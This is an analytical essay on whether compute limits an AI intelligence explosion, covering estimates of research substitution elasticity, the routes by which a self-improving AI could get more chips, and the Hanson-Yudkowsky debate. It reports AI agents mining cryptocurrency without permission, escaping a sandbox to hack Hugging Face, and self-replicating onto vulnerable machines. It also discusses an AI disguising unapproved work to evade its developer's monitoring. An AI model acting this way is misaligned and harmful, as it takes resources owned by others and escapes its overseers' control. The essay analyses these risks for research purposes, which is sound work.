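Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how AI companies spent their money. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If researchers and compute are substitutes, companies should have shifted a larger share of their spending to compute. The data consisted of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

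When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of operations, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that estimate, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu re-estimated σ, replacing the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run on it. These are experiments whose size keeps up with the company's largest training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

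The two estimates differ because the price of computation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Suppose the price of computation falls by 90 percent while the largest training run becomes 1,000 times as big. An experiment of a fixed size then costs a tenth as much, but one that is 1 percent as big as the largest run costs 100 times as much.

Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If experiments can stay the same size, they had become cheaper and companies were buying more of them, as we would expect if compute and researchers are substitutes. But if experiments have to grow, companies were paying more and more for each one because researchers could not replace them.

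The answer therefore depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Whitfill and Wu did not choose between the two versions. They had better data for the version that uses raw compute. But if that version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and it changed the result greatly.

The data is weak for both. The employee counts include people who do no research, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The biggest problem is research compute, which companies rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third as large as training compute at every company in every year, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

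Assuming a constant ratio of research compute to training compute is the biggest problem for the version with near-frontier experiments. The number of such experiments depends on that ratio, so the assumption implies that the number never changed. Such data can't easily show how companies respond when they can run more or fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

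They also repeated both calculations with several variations. With raw compute, σ fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020 on, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and, with equal weights, would limit the rise in research effort to a factor of about 300. The version with near-frontier experiments gave values between −0.77 and 0.13, all well below 1.

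Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, now describe these findings as inconclusive.

### How much compute goes to experiments

The assumed ratio of one to three also fits badly with an estimate by Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training runs of released models. The other 90 percent went to experiments, broadly defined as all training that did not directly produce a released model. Experiments would therefore have taken about nine times as much compute as final training, rather than a third as much.

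The two ratios may not measure the same things. Whitfill and Wu would also have got the same σ if the true ratio had been nine to one in every year, because their method depends only on changes in the ratio. But two estimates for the same company and year differ by a factor of 27, which shows how little outsiders know about the ratio. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they divide up their compute. Several years of such figures would let researchers replace the assumption with data.

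Other developers seem to work similarly. Cunningham and colleagues cite comparable ratios for Chinese AI companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

Companies must find experiments extremely valuable to spend such a high share of their compute on them. With nine times as much compute for final training, they could have made much larger models, but they chose to run experiments instead. This doesn't show that the experiments are irreplaceable, though. A company whose supply of chips grows every year has little reason to economize, and it may run a hundred experiments where ten well-chosen ones would do.

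### Davidson's replies

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, critics of the software-only explosion used estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson calculated in the Forethought note that a value near this would limit software progress to about six times its current pace, even with an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers. Other estimates of σ by economists would put the limit between 2 and 100 times the current pace.

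Davidson thinks these figures are too low for AI research, for several reasons. One is that economists usually estimate σ from situations in which the ratio of labor to capital changes by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. In the CES formula with equal weights, doubling labor raises research effort by 33 percent if σ = 0.5 and by 46 percent if σ = 2. These results are hard to tell apart in messy data, but with a million times as much labor, the two values of σ give results that differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

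Most estimates also measure what happens within a year or so, and longer-run estimates tend to be higher. Davidson borrows the economist Charles Jones's explanation that a factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't do much with them, but over time its managers can find ways of working that need fewer machines per person. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their own work in days or weeks.

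The factory estimates are also about having more workers rather than better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. The median guess was six times. The survey was small and the answers were guesses, but a good researcher can clearly learn more from an experiment than a bad one.

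A limit of six times also seems implausibly low to Davidson, given what unlimited talent could do with today's chips. It could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop the hopeless ones early and speed up all the software involved. A washing machine factory can't do anything quite like running a smaller experiment. But he admits that a skeptic could reasonably accept a low limit, and nobody has measured the limit.

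He also gives the deliberately extreme example that enough AI researchers could do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, without a computer. Even in principle, this doesn't help much here, because the AI researchers run on computers too and would use the same chips to do the same arithmetic far less efficiently.

### How large a useful experiment has to be

Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the experiments researchers rely on. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. In a software explosion, then, both the amount of thinking and the number of experiments would rise.

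This advantage disappears in the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model. Doubling efficiency makes both the company's experiments and its largest training run twice as effective. If an experiment must be, say, 1 percent of the size of the largest run to be informative, the company can run only as many experiments as before.

Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute in that time, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell, but algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a σ of zero. It doesn't rule out values between zero and 1, because the number of AI researchers rose rapidly over the same period and may have partly made up for the drop in experiments.

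AI researchers might also get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth the size were just as informative, a company could run 1,000 times as many. Whitfill and Wu included this possibility as a constant, which does not affect their condition for an explosion. The condition would change if the ability kept improving as AI improved.

Some methods of improving AI may need few large experiments. Davidson thinks a company needs only one good method, so a shortage of compute matters only if it blocks all of them. Better training data may be one way to progress with few large experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations per model, better data had made training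 12 times as efficient, and better designs only 3.7 times. But they did not measure how many experiments it took to produce the better data, and the results may differ for large models.

Davidson concluded that σ was most likely between about 0.83 and 1. The exact value within that range matters little at the start of an explosion but much more later. With 1,000 times the labor and equal weights, research effort rises about 10-fold at the bottom of the range and 32-fold at the top. With 100,000 times the labor, it rises about 20-fold at the bottom and 316-fold at the top. A shortage of chips might therefore stop an explosion only after it has begun.

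Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He presented this as a very tentative number in a rough research note. He also defines an explosion differently from Whitfill and Wu. A 100,000-fold rise that then levels off would meet his definition but not theirs.

### Algorithms that work better at large scale

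A further difficulty is that many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Gundlach and others that better pretraining algorithms raised efficiency about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Over six years, those rates would compound to 11-fold for small models and about 240-fold for the largest.

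If some software improvements work only in large models, that counts against a software-only explosion in two ways. These improvements will look useless in small experiments, so researchers have to run large ones to find them. And the growing supply of compute may have made past improvements look better than they would have on fixed chips.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates the second problem with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts is a model design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Suppose it makes training 1.1 times as efficient for small models and 4 times as efficient for models with 100,000 times as much compute. A company that discovers it while its models are small will eventually record a 4-fold gain if it then buys far more chips, but the gain will stay at 1.1-fold if its supply of chips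 is fixed.

Estimates of research returns that include such gains are therefore too high when the supply of chips is fixed. Davidson cites *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), among others, for this argument.

Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In another example with made-up numbers, a company uses 10²⁵ operations to train a model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ to train a better one in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen about 3.3-fold. The company can remove the effect of scale by training a model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 amount of compute. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 times as much compute to match that model, efficiency has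 risen only 2.5-fold.

Even a correction of this size could matter, because the estimated returns are so close to the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort roughly triples each year. Returns are then 1.10 if efficiency rises 3.3-fold a year, but 0.83 if it rises 2.5-fold. Davidson's numbers are only illustrations, so they don't establish that returns are below 1, but companies would need to measure the effect rather than assume it is negligible. Davidson calls on them to publish the data.

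### Progress while compute was growing

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much of the recent gain in AI capabilities had come from better algorithms and not just from more compute. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. But he stressed that compute was still an important foundation of AI research and development.

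These statements are compatible, because a company needs compute for experiments as well as for training. If Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is typical, final training runs take only about a tenth of a company's research and development compute. A model can therefore need little compute to train because researchers have already used a great deal of compute to find a better method.

McCandlish's statement is good evidence that AI can improve a lot without ever-larger final training runs. It doesn't show that people would have found the same algorithms with a fixed supply of chips, because the supply was growing the whole time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI companies were also hiring rapidly, and when researchers and chips increase together, it is very hard to tell how much of the progress would have happened without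 the extra chips.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes less than half of the company's recent acceleration to AI itself, after allowing for growth in compute. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a reason to buy more research compute, and some of the resulting speed-up is due to that compute. The estimate uses a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labor alone raises the pace by 46 percent, and doubling both inputs doubles it. However, the model is a CES function with σ equal to 1, so it assumes in advance how well labor can replace compute.

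But a fixed supply of chips can still be large. If a company's supply grew 3.3-fold a year for three years and then stopped growing, the company would have 36 times as many chips as at the start. It could repeat every experiment from the first of those years many times over. It is unclear whether that would be enough for the harder discoveries that remained. The company, or the AI, might also find a way to get more chips.

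### Testing it directly

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill begin *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by asking how much AI progress would speed up if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. Nobody can estimate this directly from past data, because no company has had so much research talent per chip.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest several ways to get better evidence. The best would be for an AI company to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though less so if AI agents replaced some of the people. The cheapest is to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

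The survey would probably reveal little about σ, since doubling one input has nearly the same effect whether σ is 0.5 or 2. A useful test needs a much larger change in the ratio of compute to researchers, which a company could create cheaply by taking chips away from a team instead of adding researchers. In the CES formula with equal weights, cutting a team's compute to a hundredth reduces its research effort to 2 percent of its original level if σ = 0.5, 10 percent if σ = 1 and 30 percent if σ = 2. Those results would be easy to tell apart, even with fairly noisy measurements.

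Such a test would have to run long enough for the team to find ways to work with fewer chips. Otherwise, it would make compute look more essential than it is. The company would also have to try the team's best ideas in a large model, because an improvement that works only in small models would be of little use.

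## How a self-improving AI would get more compute

In the second half of the usual scenario, the AI takes up all the available compute. But almost every AI chip already has an owner, and most are in use. "Available" could mean the chips the AI already runs on, its developer's other chips, chips it could pay for, chips it could hijack, or chips that nobody has made yet.

| Route | What it needs | Rough time | What limits it |
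|---|---|---|---|
| Running more copies on the same chips | More efficient software | Days to months | The least computation that the work requires |
| Getting a larger share of the developer's chips | A decision by the developer | Days | The developer's total supply and its other uses for it |
| Buying or renting chips | Money and a willing seller | Days to rent, years to build | World supply, electricity, local opposition |
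| Taking over other people's machines | The ability to break in and stay there | About an hour per machine in tests | Weak machines, and owners who can switch them off |
| Making new chips | Designs, factories, specialized equipment | Years | How fast people or robots can build factories |

These times are rough estimates. The routes are ordered by how soon each could supply a useful amount of compute, so taking over machines comes after renting them, even though breaking into a single machine can be quick.

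### How many copies one cluster can run

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a model can run a great many copies. Suppose, for illustration, that a cluster of chips trains a model by performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

A language model reads and writes in word-pieces, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Suppose the finished model needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations per word-piece. A copy that produces 100 word-pieces a second then needs 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, and the cluster could run roughly 290,000 copies if it kept its chips as busy as during training. The real number might be several times lower, because chips that generate text often have to wait for data from memory. Even 50,000 copies would far outnumber the research staff of any AI company.

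The number is so large because a model is trained on an enormous amount of text. Training usually takes about three times as many operations per word-piece as running the model. The model in this example would have been trained on about 83 trillion word-pieces, and the same cluster could generate 250 trillion in the next 100 days.

A hardware overhang is compute that already exists when an AI that can make good use of it arrives. With an overhang, the developer of the first AI able to do research could run hundreds of thousands of copies as soon as it loaded the software. Without one, a single copy might need all of the developer's chips, and the developer would have to get more before it could run a second.

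The term can also refer to all the chips in the world. If the cluster in the example had 1 percent of the world's AI compute, the world's total could run 29 million copies. But hardly any of those chips are idle, so running the copies would mean stopping other programs.

Hardware overhang often comes up in arguments about pausing AI development. If companies stopped training better models for two years while the world's stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, there would be about 11 times as many chips to run the next model. One reply is that companies would buy fewer chips if they had no better models to run on them.

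### More copies on the same chips

The fastest way to get more out of a supply of chips is to improve the software that runs on them. Engineers can store each parameter with fewer digits, handle many requests together, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If the smaller model needs half as many operations per word-piece, the cluster in the example can run 580,000 copies instead of 290,000. A change to the software that runs the model might take days, while training a smaller model takes weeks or months.

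As in Ord's equation for AI labor, doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. If efficiency doubled every six months, as Forethought estimated for AI software, the cluster could run about 1.2 million copies after a year without any new chips.

Efficiency gains can be very large over several years. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Better training methods often also reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, because they can get the same ability from a smaller one.

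Any task must require some minimum amount of computation, though nobody knows how far current models are above it. A more immediate limit is that extra copies aren't always useful. A model has to produce each word-piece before it can start on the next, so a cluster that can run 290,000 copies can't instead run one copy 290,000 times as fast. Some experiments also have to be done in order, because the result of one determines which to run next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this problem for the simple model in which better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips.

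### A larger share of the developer's chips

An AI that is useful for research will probably get more compute without asking for it, because its developer's staff will use it more. For example, the share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding rose 100-fold in six months.

If an AI's share of computing power grew 100-fold, it must have started at 1 percent or less, because a share can't exceed 100 percent. It could grow another 100-fold only if it was still no more than 1 percent after the first increase. This kind of growth can be very fast, but it doesn't last long.

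Other figures from OpenAI show the same trend. *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in OpenAI's research department generated 56 times as much text with Codex, its coding agent, in June 2026 as in November 2025. By mid-August, according to *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. Agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day that a person worked, whereas before June they had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked.

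The developer has to take this compute from something else, such as experiments, training or paying customers. The move can take just a few days. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59 percent in the training work that OpenAI analyzed. The chips allocated to other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute stays valuable under new controls and that researchers will find other uses for it.

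The same episode shows that a developer can take compute away from an AI as quickly as it can add more. OpenAI had already paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in July after a security incident. As long as people control the allocation, an AI gets a larger share only if they think its work is worth the compute, though it could mislead them about that.

### Buying more with the money it earns

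Once the developer's own chips are fully in use, more have to come from outside, and the legal way to get them is to pay. To continue the example, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, enough to run ten copies, and rents for $2 an hour. Each copy then costs 20 cents an hour. If a copy earns a dollar an hour, its owner can spend the 80 cents of profit on renting compute for four more.

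World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a similar condition for the whole economy. Growth becomes explosive if every dollar spent on running AI eventually produces more than a dollar of output. That output could be products, services or research, including research on better AI.

However, a profitable copy may not lead to an explosion. If millions of copies offer the same work, its price will fall. If every AI company tries to rent more chips at once, the rent will rise. The profit may also go to shareholders, who don't have to spend it on chips.

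The fullest model of this route is in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and two other economists. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one area of research makes research in other areas more productive. Better software, for example, could help engineers design better chips. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

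In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other areas. Growth reached a mathematical singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

Two loops can cause an explosion together even if neither could alone. To calculate whether they do, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the effects along each loop, then add the products. Progress keeps speeding up if the total is more than 1.

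Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms provides enough extra AI researchers to make further progress 0.9 percent faster, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The software loop alone then has a strength of 0.9, which is below 1, so progress slows down. But suppose the better algorithms also raise revenue by 0.5 percent, the company's compute grows by the same percentage, and each extra 1 percent of compute makes progress 0.4 percent faster. The money loop then adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which brings the total to 1.1, so progress speeds up.

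This calculation leaves out how long each loop takes. A better algorithm can create more AI researchers within days. To turn that algorithm into more chips, a company has to sell a product, collect the money, order the chips and find somewhere to put them. Ord's argument about generation times therefore applies especially strongly to the money loop. "Within six years" also allows far more time than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours.

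### How fast the world's supply is growing

Even with plenty of money, a self-improving AI could buy only the chips that exist. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, as Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90 percent interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year. Nvidia chips provide more than 60 percent of the total capacity.

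At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the world's AI compute could increase its supply at most 33-fold in a year, even if it bought every AI chip in the world. A million-fold increase in a year would have to come mostly from better software.

Growth may already be slowing. Epoch AI's data show that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. If that rate holds, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to match it, and the doubling time will rise to about nine months.

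Those chips need data centers to house them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since the Colossus 1 data center opened in August 2024. Continuing at that pace would take a lot of electricity. If each of the roughly 29,000 chips in the example cluster uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the cluster needs about 40 megawatts. A cluster 1,000 times as large would need 40 gigawatts, which is more than the average electricity demand of the United Kingdom.

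More efficient chips would only partly offset the growing demand for electricity. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year for five years, the total rises about 390-fold. Even if chips become five times as efficient in that time, running all that compute will take about 78 times as much electricity. New power plants, transmission lines and grid connections often take years to complete.

People who live near a proposed data center may also object to the noise, the water it uses or the effect on their electricity bills. Local officials can refuse permission, and a lawsuit can delay a project even if it eventually fails. An AI could help its owner find better sites or write better applications, but it couldn't do much to shorten public hearings, and residents might still object.

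Cunningham and colleagues say that power, capital and slower economic growth could limit compute, and that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI. Capital may be a limit even if AI is profitable, because investors have to pay for each data center before it earns anything.

### Why an AI might seek more compute

Companies want better products and higher profits, so their staff will give a useful AI more chips even if the AI has no interest in compute. A scenario where the AI takes over computers for itself requires the further assumption that it would try to get more compute without anyone asking it to.

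*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, makes the best-known argument that an AI would seek more computing power. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers counteract it. He argued that an AI with a goal will choose actions that make achieving it more likely. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, such as matter, energy and computing power. He concluded that the AI will try to acquire them, even if it isn't hostile or greedy and nobody mentioned resources in its goal.

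Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess. More computing power would let it search further ahead and win more games. He argued that it would try to break into other machines and copy itself unless its designers took special precautions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general version in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His thesis, which he called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. His list includes acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent, surviving, and keeping the same final goals. More computing power could help an AI with several of these.

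Bostrom described these as tendencies. An intermediate goal is worth pursuing only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which depends on the agent's situation. For example, an AI that expects to be caught breaking into a computer has a reason not to do it, whatever its final goal.

A common objection is that the argument assumes an agent that has a goal about the state of the world, plans far ahead, and keeps looking for ways to do better. An AI system need not be like that. For example, a second data center would not help a translation program that has already translated the page. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI could consist of many services, each doing a limited task with limited resources and time.

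This objection seems right that intelligence doesn't logically require a system to have open-ended goals. But it is less reassuring about the systems that companies actually build, because they train AI agents to finish long tasks and reward them for succeeding. Even without open-ended goals, an agent can look for more compute if that would help with its task and it hasn't been trained enough to respect its limits.

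There is some evidence of this. A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that ROME, an AI agent it was training, had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Mining uses computing power to earn digital money. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that nobody had told the agent to do this and its task didn't require it. The researchers attributed it to reinforcement learning, training that rewards an AI for successful actions.

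ROME is weak evidence for Omohundro's argument, since mining did not help with its task. The mining may have been a strange behavior that the agent picked up in training. Either way, it shows that an AI can start using compute for something its developers never intended, without planning to take over anything.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 fits the argument better. During security tests, some of the company's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) found that the agents had pooled computing power from separate runs and that some had begun seeking access that might help the group rather than access for their own tasks.

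This is close to what Bostrom predicted, because the agents pursued resources that would help with many goals. But they were trying to pass a test rather than make themselves more intelligent, and they were already allowed to use the computing power they pooled, but only separately. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can seek resources nobody meant them to have, though it doesn't show an AI using stolen compute to build its successor.

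### Taking over machines that belong to others

To spread to other people's computers, an AI has to gain access to a machine, obtain a copy of its own parameters, run them on that machine, and then keep running when the owner notices. Researchers call this autonomous replication.

*RepliBench*, a collection of 86 tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests these abilities separately. The first five models tested were not a credible threat, but they succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly. Banks' and cloud companies' identity checks on new customers were one of the things that stopped them.

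By the third quarter of 2025, the best models did well at obtaining money and compute in simplified, controlled tests. They had more trouble copying themselves onto the compute and keeping access to it, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute also warns that a model that passes every task might still fail to combine the steps.

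In May 2026, Palisade Research, an American organization that studies dangerous AI abilities, published an experiment in which agents broke into computers, installed working copies of a model and used the copies to attack more machines. According to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), this was reportedly the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the best success rate rose from 6 percent to 81 percent within a year, and that each successful step took about 50 minutes on average.

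Palisade had deliberately made the target computers in these tests vulnerable, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out, so the success rate would be lower against well-defended ones. Outside experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate known attacks than about an AI spreading by itself. Commercial models such as Claude copied the parameters of Qwen, a freely available model, instead of their own. To copy itself, a commercial model would first have to steal its own parameters, which its developer normally keeps on protected servers.

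Freely available models don't have that problem, since anyone can download their parameters. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that cheap models of this kind might be only months away from spreading by themselves to household devices such as smart televisions and ovens (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests with some of the security removed, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to do so.

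This would be a serious security problem, but it might not help the AI improve itself much. Suppose an AI takes over a million household devices, each performing a trillion useful operations per second, a high estimate for a television. Together they would perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, about a twelfth of what the cluster in the example does.

Even that many devices would be less useful than the cluster. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each word-piece needs at least 200 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte, and most household devices have only a few gigabytes. The AI could divide a large model among many devices, but they would have to exchange data over home internet connections, which are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data center. Training a new model would be even harder, because the chips have to share their results constantly.

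Household devices could run many copies of a small model, which might be enough for an AI to keep spreading or commit fraud. It would need data center chips to train a more capable successor. Those chips are expensive, and their owners usually watch how customers use them. An owner would probably notice if thousands of chips stopped doing their normal work. An AI that took over a data center would also depend on the owner to keep paying for electricity.

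A self-improving AI would have the best chance of getting more compute in its own developer's data centers, which already have the right chips and the AI's parameters. It might run unapproved work there and disguise it as something else, so the developer's monitoring may matter more than the security of household devices such as televisions.

### Making new chips

If an AI used all the chips in existence, it could get more compute only by making better software or more chips. AI can already help with chip design, as AlphaEvolve did at Google, but somebody still has to manufacture the chips.

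The most advanced chips require some of the most complicated factories in the world. Each one costs tens of billions of dollars and takes several years to build. It needs lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the type used for the smallest circuits. Even in a finished factory, processing a silicon wafer usually takes months.

Factories could make more AI chips sooner by making fewer chips for phones and other products. This can be done only once, as can giving the AI a larger share of its developer's compute. After that, chipmakers have to build more factories, and the companies that make lithography machines have to expand first.

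Although this is the slowest route, it might be the one most likely to keep speeding up. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops and estimates how likely each is to sustain accelerating progress by itself:

| Feedback loop | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI improves AI software | About 50 percent |
| AI improves chip technology | About 65 percent |
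| AI increases chip production | About 80 percent |

These are judgments rather than measurements, and they draw on work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the four economists behind the six-year simulation, so the two results are not independent.

Improving software and chip designs takes new ideas, which get harder to find, while increasing production mainly means building more factories of a kind people already know how to build. If AI and robots could do all the work, twice as many robots and factories could build the next ones about twice as fast, as long as materials and energy did not run short.

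But that requires robots that can mine materials, build factories and repair equipment, as well as AI that can write software. The first rounds would still depend on human workers and existing factories, so they would take years. The popular story avoids this delay by having the AI invent nanotechnology. Without an invention like that, an AI that became superintelligent through better software would still have to wait for people to build new facilities.

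## One runaway system or many improving together

An intelligence explosion is usually described as a single AI getting far ahead of everything else in the world. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a description by the economist Robin Hanson, a longtime critic of the idea. In it, one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in the AI's software architecture, and use it to make rapid progress. Hanson calls this a "local" intelligence explosion. In a distributed explosion, many AI systems and their developers improve together by copying and buying one another's advances, and none gets far ahead.

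Equations for the speed of improvement leave out rivals, so they don't settle whether one system would pull away or many would improve together. One system can pull away only if its gains stay inside it and compound faster than rivals can copy them or trade for them. Suppose a company doubles its algorithmic efficiency every month. If each discovery reaches its rivals within a week, the company is always less than 20 percent more efficient than they are. If discoveries take six months to reach them, it is 64 times as efficient.

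### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and again in person in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Hanson (2008), in *Engelbart as UberTool?*, started from a real attempt at rapid self-improvement. Douglas Engelbart, an American computer engineer, saw by 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools, and then repeat the process. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, and also showed hypertext, email and videoconferencing. Few groups have had such a head start in such an important technology, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving them. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights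 as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought a better brain was a far bigger improvement than a computer mouse, and he argued this from human evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of human DNA and have brains about a quarter the size, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. He concluded that a fairly small set of changes had made an enormous difference. He guessed that these changes came in a cascade, each making the next more likely. He expected another big jump when an AI understood AI theory well enough to do original research in it.

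Extra hardware could also start a cascade. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. Suppose it gets 10,000 times as much computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and each improvement to its code now runs on far more hardware. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI can defend the computers it has taken over against other AIs, whereas rivals can share a good design.

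Hanson replied that useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so the improvements in early humans could spread only as humans themselves did. Ideas, by contrast, spread when people talk and imitate one another, so whoever has a new idea first rarely keeps the whole benefit. Human evolution therefore shows what can happen when innovations don't spread to rivals, and Hanson asked what would stop one AI's innovations from spreading to the others. He also doubts that any single change set humans apart. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks the research points to several modest brain improvements rather than a clear difference in architecture.

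Yudkowsky's *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* answers that AI systems would be too different to share much. Even if two AIs start with identical code, each forms its own concepts when it first sees an apple, and what they have learned is then effectively in two different languages. In 2008, AI researchers often shared data but rarely transferred what one program had learned to another. Improvements to code would be hard to transfer for the same reason. An AI that could understand and adapt another system's improvements could already do AI research, so by then the explosion should have begun somewhere.

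Hanson saw this variety as typical of a young technology. Some early cars ran on steam, before the industry settled on the design that now seems obvious. He expected AI developers to settle on common designs too, because that would let them share improvements. He distinguished an AI's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that people can add separately. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, a whole industry can grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

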